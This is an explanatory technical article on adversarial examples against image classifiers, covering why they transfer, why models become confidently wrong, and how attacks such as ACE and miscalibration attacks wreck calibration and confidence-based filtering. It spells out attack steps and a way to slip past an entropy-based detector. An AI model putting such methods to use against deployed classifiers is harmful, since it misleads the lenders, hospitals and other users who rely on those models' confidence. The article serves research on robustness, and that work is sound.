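Adversarial examples made for one trained network can also fool another, which is evidence that random weights don't fully explain them. Two networks with independent random weights have almost perpendicular gradients, so a small step that fools one should barely affect the other. Transfer between trained networks must therefore come from something they both learned.

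In Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the scaled-up perturbations transferred much more often between networks trained on the same half of the data than between networks trained on different halves. This suggests that the shared errors come partly from the task and partly from the particular training images. Overfitting to the sample could explain the difference in transfer, but it doesn't easily explain why networks trained on different halves still shared so many errors.

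Non-robust features would explain the shared errors. If they do, networks that learn more from another network's non-robust features should also be fooled more often by that network's adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues trained five other types of network on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. The types that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Nakkiran's examples fit the low end of the same trend, since they did not transfer and networks learned nothing from them. Superposition can account for these results only if different networks arrange their features in similar ways. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* proposes that they do, because the arrangement depends on which features are rare and which tend to occur together in the data.

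Crawford and colleagues measured how the mixture of bugs and features changes with the perturbation budget. They attacked a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10 and checked how much each successful example changed the average output of four copies trained from different random starting weights. They counted the effect as small if the change was less than a tenth of the usual difference between unaltered images of the two classes.

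| L-infinity budget | Accuracy under attack | Successful examples with little effect on the copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Attacks with small budgets mostly exploited quirks of one network, while those with larger budgets exploited features that all the copies used. This gives another reason small perturbations transfer poorly, besides the slight differences in where the networks' boundaries lie. The measure may overstate the number of bugs, though, because it compares probabilities. A confident network's probabilities hardly change until an image is close to the boundary, even if the logits have already changed a lot.

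Different kinds of training also affect bugs and features differently. Crawford and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that still work well when changed slightly. With perturbations limited to 1/255, it reduced the share of examples with little effect on the copies from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change needed to alter the features the copies shared stayed at about 3 grey levels, whereas training on adversarial examples raised that average to about 13. Fixing the quirks of individual networks is therefore unlikely to be enough, as Engstrom and colleagues had argued.

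The explanations based on features and on superposition are the hardest to tell apart. Both predict that robust training lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, and both can explain why a new network learns something useful from perturbations. One test would be to reduce superposition in a full-sized network without changing its training images, but Gorton and Lewis know of no way to do that.

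## Why the wrong answer is often confident

Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large shift in a logit, and a large enough shift changes the model's answer. Confidence in the wrong class then grows as its logit moves further above the others.

### From a tie to near certainty

With two classes, if the wrong class leads by a logit gap of $g$, softmax gives it a probability of

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

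Each extra point of lead multiplies the odds by $e$, or about 2.7. The last column of the table is for ten classes with the other nine tied, which gives the leader the least confidence for a given lead.

| Lead of the wrong class | Odds over each other class | Confidence, two classes | Confidence, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73.1% | 23.2% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88.1% | 45.1% |
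| 4 | 55 to 1 | 98.2% | 85.8% |
| 6 | 403 to 1 | 99.8% | 97.8% |

Suppose there are two classes, the correct one starts with a lead of 4, and each grey level of a well-chosen perturbation reduces that lead by 1. After 4 grey levels the classes tie. After 6 the classifier is 88.1% confident in the wrong class, and after 8 it is 98.2% confident, as confident as it originally was in the correct class. If the lead changes at a constant rate, doubling the perturbation that produces a tie always gives the wrong class the lead that the correct class had. A classifier that is very confident on ordinary images should therefore be very confident on many adversarial ones.

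Before any perturbation, ordinary classifiers often give the top class a much higher logit than any other class. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on how to stop people copying a classifier from its outputs, reports figures for typical image networks. On the median CIFAR-10 image, the other classes together had a probability of less than one in a million, so the top logit led each of the others by at least 14. On CIFAR-100, the median confidence was 99.4%, a lead of at least 5.

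### The path to the adversarial image

Carlini and Wagner argued that probabilities make poor attack objectives because, as an image moves towards its adversarial version, the target class's logit rises almost steadily while its probability follows an S-shaped curve. To check this, they took the first 1,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, blended each image with its adversarial version in varying proportions and recorded the target's logit. The correlation between the logit and the adversarial image's share of the blend was above 0.9.

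Suppose the target class's logit starts 12 below the correct class's, and the gap closes at a steady rate. Halfway along the path, the gap is 6 and the target's probability is 0.2%. Three quarters of the way along, the gap is 3 and the probability is 4.7%. At the end, the logits are equal and the probability is 50%. Continuing in the same direction for another quarter of the distance would put the target's logit 3 above the correct class's, with a probability of 95.3%. Most of the change in probability happens close to the decision boundary, although the image changes at the same rate throughout.

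Carlini and Wagner put the average gradient at about one millionth near the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example. (They attach these figures to the cross-entropy objective, but cross-entropy is steep when the target's probability is tiny, so the figures seem to describe the probability itself.)

A correlation above 0.9 is a fairly weak test of straightness, since even the curve $x^2$ has a correlation of 0.97 with $x$ between 0 and 1. The path also ends at the closest adversarial example, so it doesn't show what happens further on. Goodfellow and colleagues went further by moving one handwritten 4 along the sign of the gradient by increasing amounts. They plotted all ten logits of a maxout network, a type of network built from nearly linear parts. The logits followed straight segments, the wrong answer stayed the same over a wide range, and the predictions became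 very extreme. This was a single image, but the confidence that researchers have measured on larger sets is consistent with this result.

### The attacker's choice of confidence

An altered image only has to get the wrong label to count as an adversarial example, so the wrong class can score just slightly higher than the next one. Adversarial examples are known for confident errors partly because Goodfellow and colleagues described them that way in the abstract of their 2014 paper.

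An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation stops almost exactly at the decision boundary. Two classes tie for the highest probability there, so neither can be above 50%. For the cat photograph with logits of 2, 1 and 0, lowering the cat's logit by 0.5 and raising the dog's by 0.5 gives each of them a probability of 45% and leaves 10% for the fox. We learn almost nothing about the network from its confidence on such examples, because the attack's stopping rule determines that confidence.

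PGD with a fixed budget keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so it usually ends up well past the decision boundary. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, the attacker uses $\kappa$ to set the wrong class's logit lead over the next class. A $\kappa$ of 20 corresponds to odds of nearly 500 million to one between the two.

A large lead also helps an adversarial example transfer. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST, attacked one, and tried the resulting examples on the other. The share that transferred rose steadily as they increased $\kappa$ from 0 and reached nearly 100% at around 20.

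The attack also affects confidence when the network and the budget stay the same. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured a ResNet-18's average confidence in its wrong answers under an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Images | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 50.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner attack, L-infinity version | 55.2% |
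| Fast gradient sign method | 58.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 61.9% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 63.8% |

Running PGD for more steps produced more confident errors. Of the four attacks, Carlini-Wagner produced the least confident errors, probably because its objective can stop rewarding a larger margin for the wrong class, while cross-entropy always rewards one.

Confidence also depends on the scale of the logits, and defensive distillation makes them about 100 times as large. If the logit for "dog" is 0.1 higher than the logit for "cat" on an altered photograph, and no other class matters, multiplying the logits by 100 is alone enough to raise the confidence from 52.5% to more than 99.99%.

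### Whether confident examples are fragile

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable* that covering part of an adversarial image often lowers the model's confidence in its wrong answer. They slid a small dark square across CIFAR-10 pictures and had a ResNet-18 classify each picture with the square in every position. In their illustration, the model kept the same label and most of its confidence for an unaltered picture wherever the square went, but lost much of its confidence on the adversarial version. Their detector averages the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, over all positions and flags a picture as adversarial if the average is high.

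Li and colleagues attribute the fragility of adversarial examples to their lying close to the boundary. If that is right, examples well past the boundary should be less fragile. The researchers didn't measure distance from the boundary, but their attacks stop at different distances from it, so comparing the attacks gives a rough test. The table gives the detector's accuracy with a 7 by 7 square on equal numbers of altered and unaltered pictures, so guessing would score 50%.

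| Attack | Where it stops | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA, which changes a few pixels | When the label changes | 96.0% |
| DeepFool | Just past the nearest boundary | 90.0% |
| Fast gradient sign method | After one step of the full budget | 85.5% |
| PGD | After many steps within the budget | 76.0% |
| APGD, the version in AutoAttack | After many steps within the budget | 75.0% |
| BIM, an earlier relative of PGD | After many steps within the budget | 62.5% |

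The boundary explanation predicts this order. Attacks that stop as soon as they succeed leave fragile examples, while attacks that keep going leave examples whose entropy looks much like that of clean pictures. The detector's score of only 73.5% on an attack that changes a single pixel fits less well, since one pixel seems unlikely to carry an image far past the boundary. The accuracies are also somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues tried several thresholds for each attack and reported the best, and someone using the detector in practice wouldn't know which attack to expect.

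The entropy formula suggests how an attacker could get past the detector. With two classes, entropy falls below the default threshold of 0.1 bits once the lead exceeds about 4.3. An adversarial example that kept a lead of 5 wherever the square was placed would therefore pass as clean. Setting $\kappa$ to 20 would leave plenty of room for the square to reduce the lead, although Li and colleagues didn't try such an attack. Fragile examples seem to be mainly those near the boundary, and an attacker can choose to make examples that lie farther from it.

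### Training and the growth of logits

Ordinary training pushes networks towards large leads. With two classes and a lead of $g$ for the correct one, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = \ln\left(1+e^{-g}\right)$$

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss on an image is 0.127 when the correct class's logit leads by 2, 0.018 when it leads by 4 and 0.0003 when it leads by 8. The loss keeps falling as the lead grows and never reaches zero. Doubling all the weights and constants in the last layer doubles every logit, which changes none of the network's answers but lowers the loss on every image it already gets right by a clear lead. Once a network classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, making the logits larger is an easy way to keep lowering the loss. The gradient shrinks as the leads grow, which slows this process but doesn't stop it.

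Training errors discourage large logits. If the wrong class's logit exceeds the correct class's by 4, the loss is about 4, and doubling the logits raises it to about 8. But networks often make very few errors on their training images, so little limits the size of the logits during training, and the higher loss appears only on new images.

Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network made confident errors even on images that had not been attacked. It had 98% accuracy and an average loss of 0.05 on training images, but 80% accuracy and an average loss of 1.2 on new ones. If the loss was almost zero on the new images it classified correctly, it must have averaged about 6 on those it misclassified, which corresponds to a probability of 0.25% for the correct class. Giving all ten classes equal probability would have produced a loss of only 2.3.

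Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, limits the growth of logits and makes networks less overconfident, but it isn't enough on its own to prevent confident errors under attack. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) used weight decay on all their networks and still measured almost total confidence on images altered with PGD.

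### Measurements on ordinary networks

The most often quoted figures come from Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 one-step attacks on MNIST, with a budget of 0.25. A linear softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 79.3% in its errors. A maxout network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The linear model was wrong more often but less confident, so the error rate is a poor guide to confidence. Two networks trained with random noise were about as confident in their errors as the maxout network, at 97.3% and 97.8%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered pictures and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

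These numbers come from old networks and a one-step attack. Longer attacks produced even higher confidence. The results below are from Hein and colleagues, who ran 80 steps of PGD against normally trained networks. The averages cover all attacked images. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Images | L-infinity budget | Confidence, unaltered | Confidence, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
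| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | 0.1 | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 94.9% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 75.1% | 99.9% |

The most striking case is the CIFAR-100 network, which got 32% of unaltered pictures wrong and had an average confidence of about 75%, yet became almost certain of its wrong answers under attack. The perturbation budget was well above the usual 8/255, so the attack could continue well past the decision boundary.

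### Adversarially trained networks

Networks that train on adversarial examples tend to be less confident in their errors, though the early evidence for this was weak. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained maxout network misclassified only 17.9% of altered digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 81.4%, which they called "unfortunately still highly confident".

In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) collected 71 robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard and trained an ordinary counterpart for every architecture. They measured overconfidence as the average confidence on wrong answers, and the robust networks were consistently less overconfident, even on unaltered images. Under PGD attacks, the ordinary networks were on average more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

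Under a PGD attack, an ordinary network is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, which reverses the usual pattern. This happens because PGD moves most images well past the decision boundary, where confidence is high, while the few that the network still gets right have been moved most of the way to the boundary, where confidence is low.

Adversarial training makes these errors less confident, likely for two reasons. It makes the logits change more slowly as the pixels change, so the same perturbation budget moves an image less far past the decision boundary. The network also still gets many examples wrong during adversarial training, and larger logits would increase the loss on each of them.

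The comparison is limited because many of the robust networks trained on extra data that their counterparts didn't have. Also, against Square Attack, which uses no gradients, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in both groups. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that the robust networks had overfitted to gradient attacks. Low confidence isn't always useful either. Two architectures were much less confident than the rest whether they were right or wrong, with or without adversarial training. One of them normalises its features and final weights, which limits the size of its logits.

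In 2026, Gonçalves and colleagues showed how the size of a network's internal signals affects its confidence. They added a small module near the end of a ResNet-18 that multiplies each channel of a layer's outputs, called activations, by a factor. The factor is between 1 and 2 in amplifying mode and between 0 and 1 in attenuating mode, which is the mode meant for use. The table gives average confidence under 100 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10.

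| Version | When right | When wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the module | 80.7% | 63.8% | 16.9 points |
| Amplifying | 92.8% | 87.2% | 5.5 points |
| Attenuating | 60.9% | 43.8% | 17.1 points |

Gonçalves and colleagues conclude that attenuation reduces overconfidence, and confidence on errors did fall by 20 points. But confidence on right answers fell by the same amount, so confidence was no better at distinguishing errors from right answers. PGD may also have worked less well on the attenuated version, which would leave its errors closer to the boundary and therefore less confident. Switching from no scaling to attenuation in the same trained network raised accuracy under PGD from 48.9% to 57.0%, but under AutoAttack only from 46.7% to 47.3%.

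The network without the module also appears to be adversarially trained. Its 63.8% can't be compared directly with the 97.6% from 2014, because the training, the images, the attack and the budget all differ. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that ordinary networks have become less confident since then.

### Far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that networks using ReLU activations give extremely confident answers to almost any input that is far enough from the training data. The proof is short:

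1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and each logit is a linear function plus a constant within each region.
2. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The input moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves.
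3. In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha s_k + a_k$, where $s_k$ is its slope along the line and $a_k$ is a constant. The class with the steepest slope eventually leads every other class by an amount that grows in proportion to $\alpha$.
4. Softmax turns a lead that grows without limit into a probability that approaches 1.

For example, if two classes have logits of $0.3\alpha + 1$ and $0.1\alpha + 4$, the first leads by $0.2\alpha - 3$. They tie at $\alpha = 15$. At $\alpha = 35$ the lead is 4 and the confidence is 98.2%, and at $\alpha = 65$ the lead is 10 and the confidence is more than 99.99%. The theorem requires that no two classes have the same linear coefficients in a region, which is almost always true of a trained network. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature doesn't prevent this high confidence, because the lead still grows without limit.

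The theorem concerns inputs that move arbitrarily far away, whereas an adversarial example stays close to a real image. The paper calls adversarial examples a "related but different" problem. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded. In experiments by Hein and colleagues, though, networks were overconfident on images too. The researchers multiplied random noise inputs until each normally trained network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of between 1.5 and 28. After they clipped these inputs back to valid pixel values, at least 98.7% still got a confidence above 95%.

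A model can be confidently wrong both far from the data and near a real image because, in both cases, a logit keeps rising in a straight line. Far from the data, the distance is so great that even a gentle slope gives that logit a large lead over the others. Near a real image, the distance is tiny, so the slope has to be steep, and the attacker looks for the steepest direction.

Some evidence suggests that networks' high confidence on noise images is related to their high confidence on adversarial examples. Hein and colleagues trained networks to have low confidence on noise images and nearby images, without showing them any adversarial examples made from real pictures. Average confidence on adversarial images made with projected gradient descent (PGD) fell from 100% to 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and to 36.9% on SVHN, but only to 85.4% on MNIST and 86.3% on CIFAR-100. An attack designed for these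 networks might have found more confident errors.

A radial basis function (RBF) network avoids the problem in both settings. It scores an input by its closeness to stored reference points, and the scores approach zero as the input moves away. Hein and colleagues proved that such a network, when softmax converts its scores to probabilities, gives all classes nearly equal probability far from the training data. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had tested a shallow RBF network on adversarial digits. It misclassified 55.4% of them, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. (Confidence could fall below 10% with ten classes because this version scored each class separately, so the probabilities didn't have to sum to one.) The drawback was that the network generalised poorly, and the deeper versions that resisted perturbations had high error rates even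 on their training images.

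## Calibration, and why it fails on adversarial examples

People use "calibrated" in two unrelated ways when they discuss adversarial examples. Some mean that an attacker has tuned the perturbation to be just large enough to change the model's answer. In statistics, a calibrated model is one whose confidence matches how often it is right.

### Perturbations tuned to be just large enough

Only attacks that search for the smallest perturbation, such as Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, tune its size in this way, and even they only approximate the minimum.

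Some searches for a step size are also quite coarse. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, introduced ACE, an attack that alters a model's confidence without changing its predicted label. ACE tries the full budget first and halves the step each time the label changes, so it can miss the largest step that keeps the label. If the budget is 0.005 and that largest step is 0.0049, ACE takes a step of 0.0025, about half of what it could have used.

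The smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary under one norm is usually not the smallest under another. Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs with weights of 3 and 1, and the attacker has to lower its logit by 4 to reach the boundary. The table gives the smallest change under each norm.

| Norm the attacker minimises | Changes to the two inputs | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
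| L0 | −1.33 and 0 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| L2 | −1.2 and −0.4 | 2 | 1.26 | 1.2 |
| L-infinity | −1 and −1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |

The tuning also applies to only one model. As the MNIST transfer tests showed, the smallest perturbations for one network rarely fool another trained on different data.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 80 of every 100 days for which the forecast was an 80% chance of rain. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the standard definition for a model. For every confidence level $c$,

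$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

Calibration describes a set of predictions, so no single prediction can be calibrated. An attacker could adjust a photograph of a cat until a model labels it "dog" with 80% confidence. The label is wrong, but whether 80% was a reasonable confidence depends on how often the model is right about the other images it labels with 80% confidence. Calibration can also vary with the choice of images. A model that is well calibrated on daytime photographs might be badly calibrated on nighttime ones.

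The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort predictions into groups, often called bins, by confidence. They take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, ignore its sign, and average the differences, weighting each by the group's size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in group $b$, and $n$ is the total. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 predictions.

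| Confidence range | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| 90–100% | 500 | 97% | 93% | 4 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.035. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, define it with the midpoint of each range instead of the average confidence, which would replace 97% with 95% in the last row and lower the ECE to 0.025. Small differences in ECE between papers may therefore come only from how it was calculated.

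A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence is useless for picking out errors. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same for correct and incorrect predictions.

### Why successful adversarial examples can't be calibrated

Take only the adversarial examples that succeeded. The model is wrong on all of them, so its accuracy is zero at every confidence level, and calibration would require a confidence of zero. But softmax probabilities sum to one, so with $K$ classes the highest can't be below their average, $1/K$. The difference in every group is therefore the group's whole average confidence, and

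$$\text{ECE} = \text{average confidence} \geq \frac{1}{K}$$

The minimum ECE on successful adversarial examples is 0.5 for two classes and 0.1 for ten. With 1,000 classes it is 0.001, but to reach it a model would have to assign equal probability to every class on every successful example. Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout network had an ECE of 0.976 on the altered digits it misclassified.

High confidence on successful adversarial examples isn't enough to show that a model is badly calibrated, because even a well-calibrated model looks overconfident when only its errors are counted. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on ordinary photographs, and 20 of every 100 predictions it makes at 80% confidence are wrong. Someone who looks at only those 20 will find 80% confidence and no correct answers. To show that a model is badly calibrated, researchers also have to include the inputs that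 it got right.

### Calibration for one attack and one budget

Calibration becomes possible when the population is every attacked input, whether or not the attack succeeded. For example, a model that still classifies 44% of test images correctly after an attack is perfectly calibrated on that population if it reports 44% confidence on every one of the attacked images.

However, this holds only for the attack and budget that produced the images. Crawford and colleagues' ResNet50 classified 66.5% of images correctly at a budget of 1/255 but only 3.7% at 3/255. If a version calibrated at the smaller budget kept the same confidence at the larger one, it would be overconfident by about 63 percentage points.

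Changing the attack can matter even more. In Croce and Hein's tests, Pang's CIFAR-10 network was right on 89.48% of images under PGD with cross-entropy and on none under PGD with the logits ratio. Calibrating it on images from the cross-entropy attack might have set its average confidence at about 89%. Under the logits-ratio attack every answer was wrong, and the highest of ten class probabilities is always at least 0.1, so the ECE could not have been below 0.1.

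### A stream that mixes clean and attacked inputs

A deployed model usually receives some attacked inputs among many ordinary ones. Suppose its predictions at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time on clean inputs. An attacker adds successful adversarial examples, also at 90% confidence, until they make up 5% of the predictions at that level. Of every 1,000 such predictions, 950 are clean and 855 of those are right. The other 50 are all wrong. Accuracy at that level is therefore 85.5%, although the model's confidence is still 90%.

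In general, if a share $q$ of the predictions at some confidence level are successful attacks, and clean accuracy at that level is $a$, accuracy falls to

$$a(1-q)$$

Attacks raise the error rate most, in relative terms, among predictions with very high confidence. If 5% of the inputs classified at 99% confidence are attacked, the error rate at that confidence rises from 1% to 5.95%, almost six times as high. At 90% confidence, the same share of attacked inputs raises it from 10% to 14.5%.

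An attacker can also concentrate the calibration error at one confidence level. Suppose a service receives 1,900 clean images and 100 adversarial ones, which make up 5% of the total. The model assigns 90% confidence to a tenth of the clean images and is right on 171 of those 190. If the attacker tunes all 100 adversarial examples to get 90% confidence too, the model's accuracy at that level falls to 171 out of 290, or 59%. The attacker could tune the confidence by adjusting $\kappa$ in the Carlini-Wagner attack.

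### Why temperature scaling can't correct it

Temperature scaling is a common way to recalibrate a trained classifier. The owner divides every logit by one number, the temperature $T$, before softmax, and chooses the value that gives the best match between confidence and accuracy on labelled data kept out of training. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence. (Defensive distillation, by contrast, uses a temperature only during training.)

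With two classes, 90% confidence means a lead of $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ for the predicted class. If 5% of the predictions at that level are successful attacks, the correct confidence is 85.5%, a lead of $\ln(0.855/0.145) = 1.77$. The owner would need a temperature of $2.20/1.77 = 1.24$. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of successful attacks.

| Attacked share of predictions at 90% | Actual accuracy | Temperature needed |
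|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 1.00 |
| 1% | 89.1% | 1.05 |
| 5% | 85.5% | 1.24 |
| 20% | 72% | 2.33 |
| 40% | 54% | 13.7 |
| 50% | 45% | None |

The last row has no solution because the predicted class of two always has a probability of at least 50%, whatever the temperature.

The owner can't determine from clean data which row applies, because the attacker chooses the attacked share and can change it from day to day. An owner who sets the temperature to 1.24 to prepare for a 5% attacked share will report 85.5% confidence on days without attacks, when the model is right 90% of the time. The attacker can also bring the reported confidence back to 90% by raising the wrong class's lead from 2.20 to 2.72, which requires a slightly larger perturbation.

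One temperature can't correct every confidence level, even if the model's owner knows what share of inputs is attacked. If that share is 5% at every level, predictions at 99% confidence need a temperature of 1.66, while predictions at 90% need 1.24. Temperature scaling also doesn't remove any errors, because changing the temperature leaves the predicted class the same, as Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) note in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*.

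### Calibration error measured under attack

*The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth, 2026) measured ECE for software that distinguishes photographs from AI-generated images. The study used real pictures from a standard collection and synthetic ones from the image generator Stable Diffusion, with 100 pictures for each of ten prompts. The attack altered only the synthetic pictures, and only in a strip across the top or bottom, where a meme might have a caption. The strip covered 22% of the picture's height, and each value in it could change by up to 16 grey levels. The attack was a version of PGD that averaged over resizing, compression and screenshot-like distortions so the change would survive being posted online.

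| Images | ECE |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.167 |
| Altered in the bottom strip | 0.251 |
| Altered in the top strip | 0.237 |

Budhkar and colleagues call this a calibration collapse, but the ECE was already poor on unaltered images, probably because the detector was underconfident. Their CLIP-based detector was right on 97% of images, so it couldn't have been overconfident by more than 3 percentage points on average, and most of an ECE of 0.167 would have to come from too little confidence. Under attack, the detector became confident in wrong answers. ECE doesn't distinguish between too much confidence and too little, so a rise of 0.07 or 0.08 may understate how much the confidence changed.

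Lu and colleagues tested CLIP itself as a classifier on images from 16 collections. They ran 100-step attacks with a budget of 1/255 and compared the entropy of CLIP's probabilities before and after. CLIP became more certain on most of the collections, while its average accuracy fell from about 64% to below 6%. When accuracy is that low, the ECE is almost as large as the average confidence, so any rise in confidence makes calibration worse.

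They also fine-tuned CLIP to keep its outputs for an altered image close to its outputs for the original. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 2/255, this version had higher robust accuracy and lower ECE than the earlier fine-tuning methods they compared it with. But keeping the outputs close can't be enough for calibration. In that test, the model's average accuracy was 45.2% on unaltered images and 20.7% on attacked ones. If it was well calibrated on the unaltered images and its confidence stayed the same under attack, it would be overconfident by about 25 points.

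### Making errors outrank correct answers

An attacker can also ruin a model's confidence without causing a single new error. ACE, the attack that halves its step until the label survives, does this by lowering the model's confidence when it is right and raising it when it is wrong:

1. Compute the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to the pixels, and keep only the signs.
2. If the prediction is correct, move every pixel one step in the direction that lowers this probability. If it is wrong, move every pixel in the direction that raises it.
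3. If the label has changed, halve the step and try again, up to a fixed number of times. If no step works, leave the image alone.

This harms anyone who uses confidence to decide which predictions to accept. A hospital might accept the 80% of predictions with the highest confidence and send the rest to a doctor. Galil and El-Yaniv measured the damage with the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over every share that a user might accept. (They call this the area under the risk-coverage curve.)

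They tested EfficientNetB0, an image network, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Its accuracy was 77.67% before and after every attack, because no label changed. The highest possible average error rate follows from its overall error rate, $e = 0.2233$. If every error outranks every correct answer, all accepted predictions are wrong until the user accepts more than a share $e$. After that, the error rate is $e$ divided by the accepted share $s$. The average is

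$$e + \int_e^1 \frac{e}{s}\,ds = e + e \ln\frac{1}{e} = 0.558$$

The table compares their results with this limit, with the lowest possible rate and with a random order.

| Order of the predictions | Average error rate among accepted predictions |
|---|---|
| Every correct answer first | 2.7% |
| No attack | 6.9% |
| Random | 22.3% |
| White-box ACE, budget 0.0005 | 29.2% |
| Black-box ACE, budget 0.05 | 30.1% |
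| White-box ACE, budget 0.005 | 55.3% |
| Every error first | 55.8% |

With a white-box budget of 0.005, ACE put the predictions in almost the worst possible order, so the least confident ones were the most reliable. A user who accepted only the 20% with the highest confidence would have got almost nothing but errors. ACE can do this because it uses the correct label of every image. That requirement is its main practical weakness, but Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that an attacker could use another accurate model's labels instead.

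The smallest budgets would be hard to use in practice. A change of 0.0005 is about an eighth of a grey level, and saving the picture as an ordinary image file would erase it. Even with the budget of 0.005, the average step was only about two thirds of a grey level, so the near-perfect reversal probably depends on sending unrounded values to the network. The black-box result is more realistic because ACE computed its gradients on ten ResNet50 networks, used only labels from the target, and took an average step of about 7 grey levels. It still left EfficientNetB0's confidence less useful than a random order.

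Other ways of estimating confidence helped only a little. White-box ACE with a budget of 0.005 raised the average error rate of an ensemble of ten ResNet50 networks from 6.3% to 51.1%, and that of a single network from 7.0% to 55.5%. Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a design that learns which inputs to reject. For one version trained on CIFAR-10, the attack raised the error rate on accepted images from 0.67% to 8.29%.

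An attack like this is hard to notice because the model's accuracy doesn't change. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that approves the applicants its model is most confident will repay. An attacker could bankrupt the lender by raising the model's confidence that applicants likely to default will repay.

ECE can also be low when a model's most confident predictions are wrong. Suppose a model makes 92 correct predictions with 91% confidence and 8 wrong ones with 99%. If all 100 fall in the same group, the average confidence is 91.6% and the accuracy is 92%, so the ECE is only 0.004.

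### Raising, lowering and scrambling confidence

The underconfidence and overconfidence attacks of Obadinma and colleagues also keep the label the same, but they push confidence in one direction on every input, so the attacker doesn't need to know the correct labels. Two further attacks by the same researchers combine them. The maximum miscalibration attack follows the same rule as ACE, raising confidence in errors and lowering it in correct answers. The random confidence attack moves the model's confidence towards a random target for each input, so the resulting confidence scores look more natural but mean very little.

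Obadinma and colleagues prove that maximum miscalibration can raise the ECE as far as $1 - a/K$, where $a$ is accuracy. At worst, the errors, a share $1-a$ of the predictions, get 100% confidence and are off by 1. The correct answers, a share $a$, get the lowest possible confidence, $1/K$, and are off by $1 - 1/K$. Together,

$$(1-a) \times 1 + a\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) = 1 - \frac{a}{K}$$

The same kind of calculation works for the other attacks. The table assumes a classifier with ten classes and 90% accuracy, and an attacker who can set confidence to any level.

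| Attack | Confidence afterwards | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 100% on everything | 0.10 |
| Random confidence | Evenly spread from 10% to 100% | 0.36 |
| Underconfidence | 10% on everything | 0.80 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 100% on errors, 10% on correct answers | 0.91 |

An overconfidence attack can't raise an accurate model's ECE much, because the model has little room to become overconfident on average. But if every prediction gets 100% confidence, users can't use confidence to find the errors, which is arguably as bad for them as the underconfidence attack that gave an ECE of 0.80. ECE is therefore a poor way to rank these attacks by harm.

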